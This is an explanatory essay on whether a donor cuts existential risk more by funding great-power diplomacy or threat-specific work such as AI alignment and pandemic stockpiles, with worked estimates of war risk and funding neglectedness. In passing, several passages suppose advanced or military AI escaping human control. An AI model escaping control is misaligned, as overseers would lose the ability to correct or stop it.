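# Choosing between general peace-promotion and threat-specific funding to reduce existential risk

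## The donor's choice and the ideas it rests on

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Common examples include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI that escapes human control. A donor with $10 million who wants to lower this risk could pay for years of meetings between American and Chinese experts, in the hope that the two countries become less likely to fight. The donor could instead fund researchers who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, or buy masks and air filters for the next pandemic.

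Because an existential catastrophe involves a permanent loss, a war that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation recovered, though it would be among the worst events in history. A donor may well want to prevent such a war for its own sake, but the comparison with AI safety or pandemic defences depends on how much the war would raise the chance of a permanent loss.

A grant for the meetings is an example of general cooperation funding, which aims to reduce war or tension between states, whatever danger that tension might worsen. The meetings are a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states. (If serving officials join, it becomes Track 1.5.) Grants for the AI research and the masks are threat-specific funding, because each targets one named danger. A donor can also fund single-threat cooperation, such as talks between rival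 states about AI alone.

### War as a risk factor

The case for treating diplomacy as work on existential risk is based on an idea from public health. Researchers who measure the world's burden of disease sort ill health by its direct causes, such as cancer and heart attacks. They also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking isn't a disease itself but makes several diseases more common. Toby Ord, a philosopher who previously worked on global health, applied the same method to existential risk. He treats pandemics, asteroids and AI like the diseases, and war between great powers like smoking. Great powers are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them, today mainly the US, China, Russia and India. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for anything that raises existential risk by making several dangers worse.

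Ord describes how to measure a risk factor in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by a charity that gives career advice. If great-power war were ruled out for the next hundred years, total existential risk would fall by some amount, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That amount is the attributable risk of great-power war, which Ord guesses to be about a tenth of the total. Because it is measured in percentage points of existential risk, a donor can compare it with the risk from pandemics or asteroids. Ord thinks this corrects a prejudice among people who worry about extinction, who tend to regard an asteroid researcher as one of their own and someone who tries to calm tensions between China and America as an outsider, even though the risk from asteroids is far below 1% a century.

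Attributable risks overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Suppose total risk is ten percentage points, and two of those points come from a scenario in which war breaks out, both sides rush to deploy unsafe AI, and they lose control of it. Preventing the war would remove those two points, and so would making the AI safe. When the donor is choosing where to start, each project should be credited with two points, much as a smoker's death from lung cancer counts among both tobacco deaths and cancer deaths. But a donor who funds both projects and expects to remove four points has counted the same catastrophe twice.

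The size of a risk factor also depends on the size of the dangers it makes worse. Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 a century. A one-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that multiplied this risk by ten would add less than one in 20,000. A source of tension that raised a 5% risk by a tenth, to 5.5%, would add half a percentage point, about a hundred times as much. So a donor who funds peace needs a view on how large the risks from AI and engineered pathogens are. If they are small, much of the existential case for peace disappears, and what remains rests mostly on the danger from nuclear weapons.

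Ord himself calls the risk-factor idea "a dangerous observation". He worries that people who care about existential risk will use it to justify generic work on things everyone already thinks important, instead of working on specific, neglected dangers. Great-power war could be a very large risk factor and still be a poor target for funding if so many things affect it that one more grant makes hardly any difference.

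### Good done per extra dollar

Getting from the size of a problem to the value of a grant takes two more numbers. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, first created the scheme that most donors in this field use, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it exact definitions. Good done per extra dollar is the product of three terms:

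- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

"Percentage of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first term and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and third terms. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollars, which is what the donor wanted to know.

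In a hypothetical example, Problem A carries two percentage points of existential risk, and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Experts think doubling this spending would solve 5% of the problem. The donor's $10 million is a tenth of that doubling, so it would solve roughly 0.5% of the problem. This would reduce existential risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which is a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

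Problem B is twice as large, at four percentage points, and equally tractable, but the world already spends $10 billion a year on it, so another $10 million is an increase of only 0.1%. That solves 0.005% of the problem and removes 0.0002 percentage points of risk. The same grant to the smaller problem does fifty times as much good.

80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. On that curve, the first 10% increase in resources achieves slightly more than a tenth of what a doubling would, and the grant to Problem A would solve 0.69% of it instead of 0.5%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs. Tractability is by far the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because it requires a forecast, while the other two mostly require measurement. Cotton-Barratt (2014),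 in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar formula from a model of research problems of unknown difficulty, which at least gives tractability a mathematical meaning. Tractability is also an expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. Tractability estimates for both diplomacy and AI research depend heavily on this convention.

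The formula works best for comparing similar problems, and peace and pandemic defence are not similar. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem will tend to rate higher than a broad one. Malaria, for example, looks better than "global health" because someone picked it out of global health for being promising. A donor who compares the whole of world peace with the most promising-looking part of AI safety puts peace at a similar disadvantage.

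Other mistakes favour the broad problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, Lizka's notes on back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes two of them. One is to define the problem differently for different terms. A donor might make peace work look both enormous and neglected by counting all the benefits of peace between America and China as scale, but counting only the budgets of a few dialogue organisations as spending and leaving out the two governments' diplomats.

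Lizka calls the other mistake the "cause-stuffing pump". An analyst might start with a plan to vaccinate 100 people, then redefine the problem to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. This increases scale about a thousandfold. A common rule of thumb is that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 between problems, so the analyst divides tractability by 100 and concludes that the plan is now ten times better, even though it still vaccinates the same 100 people. The donor could make this mistake with either option. "Hostility between nations" is a much bigger problem than anything a dozen retired officials can affect, and "making the arrival of advanced AI go well" includes a great deal that no alignment laboratory will work on. Lizka's remedy is to define the problem by what the grant could plausibly reach, and to use that definition in all three terms.

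### Broad and targeted attempts

Choosing between promoting peace and funding work on a single danger is one case of a wider choice between broad and targeted attempts to improve the far future, which Beckstead (2013) set out in a philosophy thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Broad attempts rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. If a child's blindness is cured, for example, the parents have more time, the school has money for other pupils, and the effects spread through everyone these people go on to meet. Targeted attempts aim at something specific, such as stopping an asteroid. Beckstead places better education for talented young people at the broad end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere between the two.

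For targeted work, Beckstead points out that the threats are real and that markets, governments and philanthropists have weak incentives to deal with them. Preventing extinction is also worthwhile even for someone who knows almost nothing about what the far future will be like. And the donor can ask answerable questions: which risks are largest, and what would reduce them most? People have already had some success, for instance in finding most of the large asteroids near Earth. (Beckstead's list of past successes also includes institutions that make war less likely, so this argument doesn't belong to the targeted side alone.)

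The argument for broad work starts from the fact that people predict badly. Many changes that shaped later centuries, such as the rise of Christianity, had consequences that no contemporary could have planned for, and better education or wiser politics may do good in ways that no one can foresee. Beckstead adds a calculation, with made-up numbers, to show that ripple effects needn't be trivial. It assumes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends humanity. If faster development got the world through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war would fall by a hundredth. Multiplying the four figures gives a reduction in existential risk of one in 100 million, which is worth 100 years of civilisation if its expected future is ten billion years. Beckstead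 grants that someone else might calculate minus 100 years, so the example supports the claim that indirect effects can be large but is much weaker evidence about whether they are good or bad.

Targeted plans in new fields are often speculative, and the people carrying them out may have little idea whether they are making progress. Broad plans rest on untested assumptions about ripple effects. Beckstead wrote in his thesis that no one knows where on the range from targeted to broad the best opportunities lie. Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, later reported that Beckstead had become less sceptical of targeted changes.

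Several writers have defended broad work by pointing to its historical record. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, collects their examples. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate well over long distances. This person might help by becoming a teacher or resisting threats to the advance of science, but drafting telephone designs would be useless. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, imagines an Englishman in 1500 who sets out to prevent the end of humanity and spends his life researching the Devil. The researcher Brian Tomasik lists causes an altruist could sensibly have backed even in 1800, starting with world peace.

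Tomasik's example is the one that bears on the donor's choice. It makes a good case that peace would have been a sound goal in 1800, but it doesn't include anyone who funded peace efforts then and succeeded. A goal can remain sound over time even if every affordable way of pursuing it fails, which is why the formula has a separate term for tractability.

Ord replies differently, arguing that earlier centuries are a poor guide because they had so few threats for a donor to target. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in 500 million, so the natural risk must be far lower than 1%. Ord thinks nearly all of today's risk comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century. A donor now has to worry about engineered pathogens, which didn't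 exist for the Englishman of 1500. Ord's argument seems right about nuclear weapons and pathogens, because we already know how they could cause harm. It is less reassuring about dangers still to come, where a donor may be guessing nearly as blindly as the Englishman was.

Ord also notes that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, which counts heavily against broad efforts under the three-factor formula. But "broad" in that comparison includes things like education and science, so the ratio is a poor guide to the funding for a particular kind of broad work, such as unofficial talks between Washington and Beijing. A donor has to count that funding separately.

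### What "broad" can mean

The terms "broad" and "narrow" cause part of the difficulty. In 2015 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether people debating broad and narrow work were confusing themselves by using the terms for several different properties. At least three of these properties matter to the donor.

Grants differ in the length of the causal chain, meaning how many things have to happen between the grant and the fall in risk, and in the number of separate paths by which they could help. Some writers reserve "direct" and "indirect" for the length of the chain, and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths. The wiki entry's example of work with many steps and many paths is promoting peace. The opposite is handing out bed nets, which protect people from mosquitoes in one way and in about three steps.

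Made-up odds show why the two properties need separate names. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of working. Along a single path, the plan succeeds about a third of the time. With three independent paths of that length, at least one succeeds about 70% of the time. Extra paths can therefore make up for long chains, but only if the paths are independent, and in practice they tend to share a beginning. If all of them depend on one minister who has a 10% chance of listening, the plan has at best a 10% chance of working, however many benefits would follow. Wiblin made the same observation about lobbying for changes in education policy, where every benefit depends on the law changing. Dialogue between great powers has a similar bottleneck at the point where experts report back to officials.

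The remaining property is the number of possible futures in which the work would be useful. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, tie this to how much a donor claims to know. Someone who thinks the coming decades are dangerous, and is fairly sure which dangers matter most, should work on those. Someone who thinks the period is dangerous but can't say where the worst threat will come from has reason to work on risk factors, such as international cooperation. A donor who doubts everyone's list of threats can hold this view without any special enthusiasm for diplomacy.

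### Six kinds of grant

The table applies these tests to six things donors can fund. The placements are rough, and someone who knows a particular programme well might move it one column in either direction.

| Grant | Steps between money and lower risk | Paths | Futures in which it helps | Kind of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN peacekeeping advocacy | Very many | Many, mostly weak | Most | General cooperation |
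| US–China strategic dialogue | Many | Many, after a shared bottleneck | Most in which the two remain rivals | General cooperation |
| Nuclear hotlines | Few once a line exists, several before that | One main path | Those with a nuclear crisis that leaders want to stop | Single-threat cooperation |
| AI dialogue between rival states | Many | Few | Those in which rivalry makes AI more dangerous | Single-threat cooperation |
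| AI alignment research | Several | Few | Those in which AI is dangerous and developers use the results | Threat-specific |
| Protective equipment stockpiles | Few | One | Most with a severe respiratory pandemic | Threat-specific |

Peacekeeping advocacy takes the most steps to reduce existential risk. Advocates have to persuade governments to pay, the UN has to send a mission, and the mission has to keep a ceasefire. But UN missions mostly go to civil wars, and calming one may not make war between great powers less likely. The humanitarian case can therefore be excellent even if the effect on existential risk is small. A strategic dialogue between Americans and Chinese addresses great-power relations much more directly, and if it does improve them, it reduces the risks from nuclear weapons, AI and pandemics together.

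Stockpiles are at the other end, with a short chain in which somebody buys respirators, stores them and hands them out. Respirators filter both natural and engineered viruses, and nobody has to know the pathogen beforehand, so although the grant addresses only pandemics, it is useful in a wide range of them. Alignment research has a longer chain than people sometimes assume when they call it direct. Researchers must find a method, the method must work on systems more capable than those they tested, and the companies that build such systems must adopt it.

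Some interventions are hard to classify as general or threat-specific. A hotline is meant to stop nuclear war by misunderstanding, which makes it look threat-specific, but two governments have to agree to it, and in a crisis they could use it to talk about anything. Private donors can't install a hotline, but they can pay for studies and meetings that might persuade governments to do so, which adds steps to the chain between the donation and the benefit. An AI dialogue between rival states combines a long chain with few paths to a benefit. This is the most fragile combination in the table, because one failed step can eliminate the whole benefit. Advocates of such a dialogue have to argue that the possible benefit is large enough, or agreement likely enough, to make up for that.

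Peace work can also be narrow. One of Wiblin's examples of a narrow project was trying to stop a war between India and Pakistan, which has a single aim and a clear test of success. A grant can even become broader or narrower while the grantee stays the same. The same retired officials could spend their first day on general relations between Washington and Beijing, their second on military uses of AI, and their third on laboratory accidents. A donor who pays for all three days funds both broad and narrow cooperation, and can change the mix by asking for a different agenda.

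## Estimating how much risk depends on relations between great powers

To estimate how much existential risk is attributable to great-power war, a donor has to compare the risk given the wars and rivalry likely in the coming century with the risk in a hypothetical world where great powers never fight but everything else stays as similar as possible. Nobody can observe that hypothetical world, so all the published figures are judgements, and they differ considerably in what they count.

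### Ord's estimates

Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guesses that great-power war accounts for up to a tenth of that, or about 1.7 percentage points. He gives AI that isn't aligned with human values a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, engineered pandemics one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each. Great-power war would therefore account for up to half as much risk as engineered pandemics and up to a sixth as much as AI.

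Even if ruling out great-power war removed all nuclear risk, this would explain only 0.1 of the 1.7 points. The other 1.6 points must come from war, or preparation for war, making AI, pathogens and other dangers worse. If ruling out war reduced each of those risks by the same proportion, the reduction would be slightly less than a tenth. A donor who accepts that great-power war accounts for a tenth of total risk, but puts AI risk at 1% instead of 10%, would have a total of 7.7% and should attribute about 0.8 points of it to great-power war.

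In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the four risks but gave no new numbers. He had rounded his earlier estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed that much. But he judged that climate risk had fallen, and that nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likely end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. He had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

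Ord saw both good and bad developments in pandemic and AI risk. He counted stronger government interest in AI safety as good news and the race to build AI as bad. But the race he described was mostly between companies such as Microsoft and Google, so better relations between the US and China wouldn't stop it.

Surveys since then have estimated particular risks. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 experienced forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 4.5% among experts and 1% among forecasters. (The experts' median is 5% in a later version of the study, presented by Harvard Kennedy School.) Respondents considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly across rivalries. Ten million deaths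 would be about one person in 800, so these are not estimates of existential risk.

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked and what the question is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. If progress is slow, the median falls to 2%. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Its 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and the organisers acknowledge that people mostly go to such a summit because they already think the risk is high.

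In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, while AI experts put it at 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared superforecasters and domain experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so the short-term record doesn't show which group to believe about long-term risk. If a donor applies Ord's one-tenth to AI risks of 2% and 25%, great-power war contributes 0.2 or 2.5 percentage points of risk through AI alone.

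### The chance of war

The researcher Stephen Clare starts his estimate of the risk of great-power war from the historical record. Studies he cites in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* found about two general wars a century among the great powers over the past 500 years, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. If that rate holds, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 is close to 80%.

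But there hasn't been a great-power war for about 80 years, and if the chance of one were 2% a year, a gap this long would have only a 20% chance of occurring. Perhaps nuclear deterrence, trade or the spread of democracy has made war less likely, or perhaps the world has been lucky. Suppose a donor initially gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that the chance is still 2% a year, and that it has been 0.5% a year since 1945. Eighty years without war have a 67% chance on the second hypothesis, about 3.4 times the chance on the first, so the donor ends up 23% confident in the first. The chance of a great-power war by 2100 is about 78% on the first hypothesis and 31% on the second. Weighting these by the donor's confidence in each hypothesis gives about 42%. Clare used a similar method, with different inputs, and got 45%.

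Clare's other estimates are similar but describe different events. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which Clare wrote in 2021, gives a one-in-three chance of a war on the scale of World War II or larger within 100 years. A year later, Clare gave about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than World War II. The newer profile for 80,000 Hours gives about a 30% chance by 2050 of any war with a great power on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A border war in which China and India lost a combined 2,000 soldiers would qualify, but it might barely affect existential risk. A donor who multiplies the 30% by the damage from a third world war will therefore greatly overestimate the expected damage.

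Opinion surveys can also mislead, because the share of experts who expect an event can be mistaken for its probability. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, asked 447 strategists and foresight experts what they expected in the next ten years. More than 40% expected a world war, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of a world war rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one should rise from zero to 100%. The increase in the Taiwan figure does suggest that experts are more worried than they were.

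### Extrapolating from past wars

Most wars stay small. In the Correlates of War dataset, which covers 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers in battle. The mean is 334,000, because a few wars were enormous, and World War II alone had almost 17 million battle deaths. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated that the chance of a war falls by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in deaths. A pattern like this is a power law:

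Chance that a war kills at least *x* people = *C* × *x*^(−0.48)

Here *C* is a constant. The chance of a war falls slowly as deadliness rises: because 10^0.48 is about 3, a war ten times as deadly as another is a third as likely. For something like human height, by contrast, a value ten times the average is practically impossible.

If the pattern holds for wars larger than any on record, it implies some chance that a war would cause extinction. A war with 8 billion battle deaths would be about 470 times as large as World War II, or 2.7 tenfold increases, which makes it about 19 times less likely. One war in 95 was as large as World War II, so roughly one in 1,800 would kill everyone. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller properly fitted a power law to the data and estimated that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. A new war starts about every two years,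 so Clare calculates a 1.5% chance of extinction from 50 wars over the next century.

Clare thinks this estimate is too high, although some of the errors lower it. Many of the 95 wars were fought with cannons and horses, and probably tell us little about how destructive a modern war could be. The data also leave out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, four billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, which raises the chance by about 40% if wars follow Richardson's pattern.

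The arguments that a power law overestimates the risk of enormous wars seem stronger. The formula isn't capped at the size of the human population, so it gives a war with 80 billion deaths a third of the chance of a war with 8 billion. A conventional war would become logistically harder as it grew, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone was dead. Other curves fit the data about as well as a power law, and most of them make enormous wars much rarer, but there have been too few large wars to tell which curve is right.

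Braumoeller's figure is an average over all wars between states, so donors could also misapply it. Preventing a war between two small countries doesn't reduce the risk of extinction by one in 3,300, because nearly all of that risk comes from wars that could draw in countries with weapons of mass destruction.

Clare also added up the risk from each source. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at around 0.01% over the next hundred years, and Clare attributes half of this, 0.005%, to escalation in a major war. Clare then assumes that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting each contribute the same amount, which gives a total of 0.025%, or one in 4,000. This estimate is very rough. It assigns AI the same 0.005% as nuclear escalation for no stated reason except symmetry, while Ord's figure for AI risk from all causes is 2,000 times as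 large.

From these two methods, Clare estimates a 0.025% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. Clare guesses that wars that cause permanent damage short of extinction, for instance by destroying civilisation beyond repair, add about as much risk again. That gives the profile's final range of 0.05% to 2%. This range covers only the direct effects of war. It excludes, for example, a catastrophe caused by an unsafe AI system that a country releases in peacetime because of hostility with another country.

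### Pathways from rivalry to catastrophe

Clare's earlier work cast a wider net. The report for Founders Pledge lists five ways in which great-power tension could lead to an existential catastrophe:

- Countries fail to cooperate against a danger that they could have contained together.
- Competition between them leads to a disaster with a new technology.
- They fight a nuclear war.
- A totalitarian state wins a war and makes its rule permanent.
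- A war leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster.

The first two can happen without anyone firing a missile, and Clare found that most of the risk came from them.

In 2022 Clare published a revised model that put the total risk at 1% to 2% by 2100. The nuclear pathway contributes little to this total. An earlier estimate had put the chance that a nuclear war between America and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out the sun and crops fail, at 11%. Clare cut this to perhaps 5% because the climate research behind it is controversial. Even a severe winter would probably leave survivors. For permanent totalitarian rule, Clare multiplied a 1% chance that a war leads to a worldwide takeover by a 1% chance that the takeover lasts for ever, which gives one in 10,000 if a war occurs. This pathway still raises the question of whether peace efforts could help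 the wrong side. The chance that a second disaster kills the survivors of a war is also on the order of one in 10,000.

More than 99% of the total comes from military technologies that don't exist yet. This pathway has three steps. First, somebody must invent a weapon of enormous power, which Clare thinks is more than 50% likely. Somebody must then use it, deliberately or by accident, with a chance of 30% to 70% if there is a great-power war and 5% to 30% if there isn't. Finally, its use must cause an existential catastrophe, which Clare puts at 0.5% to 25% in wartime and 0.1% to 15% in peacetime. Clare can't say what the weapons would be, and compares this to being a researcher in the 1930s who had seen the damage done by mustard gas and machine guns but couldn't foresee the atomic bomb.

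So the model's total depends almost entirely on a guess about weapons that nobody can describe. Clare expected more research to change some inputs by a factor of ten. Several academics disliked the whole exercise, pointing out that the model has no feedback loops. For instance, new weapons can make rivals more hostile, which leads to more new weapons.

For a donor, the most important omission is probably tension short of war. Failure to cooperate was the first pathway in 2021, but Clare left it out of the 2022 total because even the direction of its effect was uncertain. Tension makes treaties harder to agree and may push governments to develop dangerous technology in a hurry. But countries that distrust each other might also build better defences or try different policies, so that one bad decision doesn't ruin everybody. The harmful effects seem likely to be larger. Because the model leaves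 them out, it would assign no value to a dialogue that improved cooperation on pandemics without changing the chance of war.

Clare noted that the 1% to 2% estimate is close to Ord's 1.7 percentage points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Clare had calibrated the 2021 model against the few earlier estimates of long-term risk from great-power conflict, presumably including Ord's, so the two aren't independent. They also measure different things. Ord's figure is the risk that would be eliminated if there were no great-power war, while Clare's is all the risk on the pathways, including accidents with new weapons in a century without any such war.

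### What would disappear without war

The example below shows how much this matters, using illustrative values from within Clare's ranges. In each row, the risk is the product of the first four figures.

| | Chance of this case | Dangerous weapons invented | Weapons used | Catastrophe if used | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 35% | 70% | 50% | 6% | 0.735% |
| No great-power war | 65% | 70% | 15% | 3% | 0.205% |
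| Total as things stand | | | | | 0.94% |
| War ruled out | 100% | 70% | 15% | 3% | 0.315% |

If great-power war became impossible, the total risk would fall from 0.94% to 0.315%, a reduction of about 0.62 percentage points, or two-thirds. The reduction is smaller than the 0.735% in the first row because the 35% of futures that would have had a war would still carry the same risk as the peaceful ones, where somebody may still invent the weapons and set them off.

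In general:

Attributable risk = chance of war × (risk if there is a war − risk if there isn't)

In the example, this is 35% × (2.1% − 0.315%). No grant will eliminate war, so the formula is useful for estimating the effect of making war less likely. Lowering the chance of war by one percentage point reduces existential risk by about 0.018 percentage points, or 1 in 5,600.

The example also allows a first comparison with threat-specific work. Making war a tenth less likely, from 35% to 31.5%, removes about 0.06 percentage points of risk. Making the weapons a tenth less likely to cause a catastrophe when someone uses them removes about 0.09, because this helps in peacetime too. Reducing the chance of war therefore removes about a third less risk, even if both cuts are equally hard to achieve, and Clare guesses that conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce than a specific risk.

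Other inputs from the same ranges give very different answers. With the chance of war still at 35%, and every other figure at the bottom of its range, the attributable risk is about 0.025 points. With every figure at the top, and a 90% chance that someone invents the weapons, it is about 4.1 points. The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all the guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, a donor who reports 0.62 points without this spread greatly overstates how precisely anyone knows the risk.

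The example also assumes that peace leaves the other columns unchanged, but that depends on how the peace comes about. If great powers stop fighting because they trust each other more, they may also spend less on new weapons and handle existing ones more carefully. If the chance of invention then falls to 60% and the chance of use in peacetime to 10%, the remaining risk is 0.18%, and peace has removed 0.76 percentage points. If the powers avoid war only by frightening each other with larger arsenals, invention might rise to 90% and peacetime use to 20%. The remaining risk would then be 0.54%, and peace would have removed only 0.4 points. A donor who funds diplomacy mostly hopes for the first kind of peace, so an estimate based only on the number of wars may undervalue the work when it succeeds.

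### Counting the same catastrophe twice

A donor might want to add the effects of tension that Clare's model leaves out. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics total 13.3 percentage points. If better relations between great powers cut both risks by 5%, that would add 0.67 points to the 0.62 from the worked example, for a total of about 1.3.

This sum is probably too high. Some of the dangerous new weapons in the example would be AI systems or engineered pathogens, so a war in which a military AI escapes human control is counted in both figures. If everything in the smaller figure is double-counted, the true total is 0.67. Without knowing the overlap, the donor can say that the total is between 0.67 and 1.3.

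A donor who funds both peace work and AI safety faces the same overlap, but for grants of a realistic size, adding the two benefits causes negligible error. Suppose that one of Ord's 1.7 points for great-power war comes from AI disasters that rivalry makes more likely, and is therefore also part of his ten points for AI. If one programme reduced AI risk by a fifth and another reduced the war factor by a fifth, adding their separate effects would give a reduction of 2.33 points, while the true reduction would be 2.29. The overlap is the shared point multiplied by both cuts, 1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. With cuts of a thousandth each, the overlap would be a millionth of a point.

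Double counting is a more serious problem when someone is calculating total risk. Most estimates of AI risk already include the effect of rivalry, because forecasters expect rivalry. One respondent to the survey of AI safety leaders gave as a reason that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence". A donor who takes that survey's median of 25% and adds 2.5 percentage points because rivalry makes AI more dangerous has counted rivalry twice. The right procedure is to keep the 25% and estimate what the risk would be without rivalry. If the answer is 22.5%, then 2.5 of the original 25 points are attributable to both AI and rivalry.

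The shares of risk attributable to AI, war and pathogens can add up to well over 100%, because a single catastrophe can count towards more than one share. Given rapid AI progress, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI. War could still account for more than the remaining third. Many of the forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of almost every route to catastrophe, and a catastrophic war fought with AI would count towards the shares for both AI and war.

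## Counting the money and people already at work

To measure how neglected a field is, a donor divides by the amount already spent on it. Deciding whose spending to count is hard, and for peace a donor could argue for any total from about $1 million to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Logarithmic returns

Dividing by existing spending makes sense if money achieves less as a field grows. The logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, has this formula:

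Share of the problem solved = *d* × log₂(1 + *x* ÷ *S*)

Here *S* is what the field already spends, *x* is the new money, and *d* is the share of the problem that doubling the spending would solve. For a small grant, the share solved is almost exactly proportional to *x* ÷ *S*. If doubling the spending solves 5% of the problem, then $1 million solves 0.072% in a field with $100 million and 0.036% in a field with $200 million. The reasoning is that funders pick the best projects first, so new money goes to weaker projects in a field that already has more funding.

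A donor making a large grant to a tiny field needs the full formula. If a field spends $1 million a year, a $10 million grant is ten times the existing budget, but it doubles the field's funding only about 3.5 times. Treating it as ten doublings overstates the benefit almost threefold. Even the estimate based on 3.5 doublings is an extrapolation, since nobody has seen what the field would do with that much money.

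Returns can also rise before they fall. Suppose a series of meetings costs $300,000 a year for travel, interpreters and staff. The first $150,000 buys nothing unless someone provides the rest, whereas on a logarithmic curve the first dollars do the most good.

The right value of *S* also depends on whether results accumulate. Alignment researchers build on earlier findings, so *S* should include some past spending. A dialogue loses much of its value when it stops meeting, so this year's budget is the better measure for it. A donor who uses annual spending for both will overestimate how quickly a fast-growing research field is becoming crowded.

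### From defence ministries to unofficial talks

The broadest estimate of spending on peace includes military budgets, but most of that money is spent for other ends. Governments buy weapons mainly to deter or defeat rivals, and some purchases make war more likely. Counting military budgets would make peace one of the least neglected problems in the world, since the US spent $801 billion on its military in 2021 and China spent $293 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' profile of great-power conflict. Diplomatic budgets have a milder version of the same problem, because they also pay for work such as issuing visas, which does little to prevent a great-power war.

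Clare tried to allow for this when counting people. He assumed that 250,000 US government employees and 10,000 researchers in think tanks and universities work on issues broadly related to great-power war, and that 5% of their effort goes to the issues that matter most. That gives about 13,000 people. For comparison, 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that about 400 people worked on existential risk from AI.

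The comparison of 13,000 with 400 is now mainly of historical interest. The 13,000 depends almost entirely on the 5%, which is a guess. At 1% it would be 2,600, and at 20% it would be 52,000. The 400 is badly out of date, since the main AI safety funders now employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on grantmaking alone. The figures also differ in scope, because the 13,000 covers a slice of the whole US foreign-policy establishment, while the 400 covers a specialist niche within work on AI.

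Government aid is a narrower measure. *Peace & Security Aid in Crisis* (Li, Biller and Rotmann, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, counts about $7.6 billion that donor governments and international bodies spent on civilian peacebuilding and conflict prevention over 2021–23, or $2.5 billion a year. Two-thirds of it came from Germany, the EU and the US. Including demining, security reform and help for former fighters, the study's figures imply about $4.3 billion in 2023. But only $635 million to $845 million of the narrower total went to countries that weren't already in acute crisis, which is closer to what most people mean by prevention.

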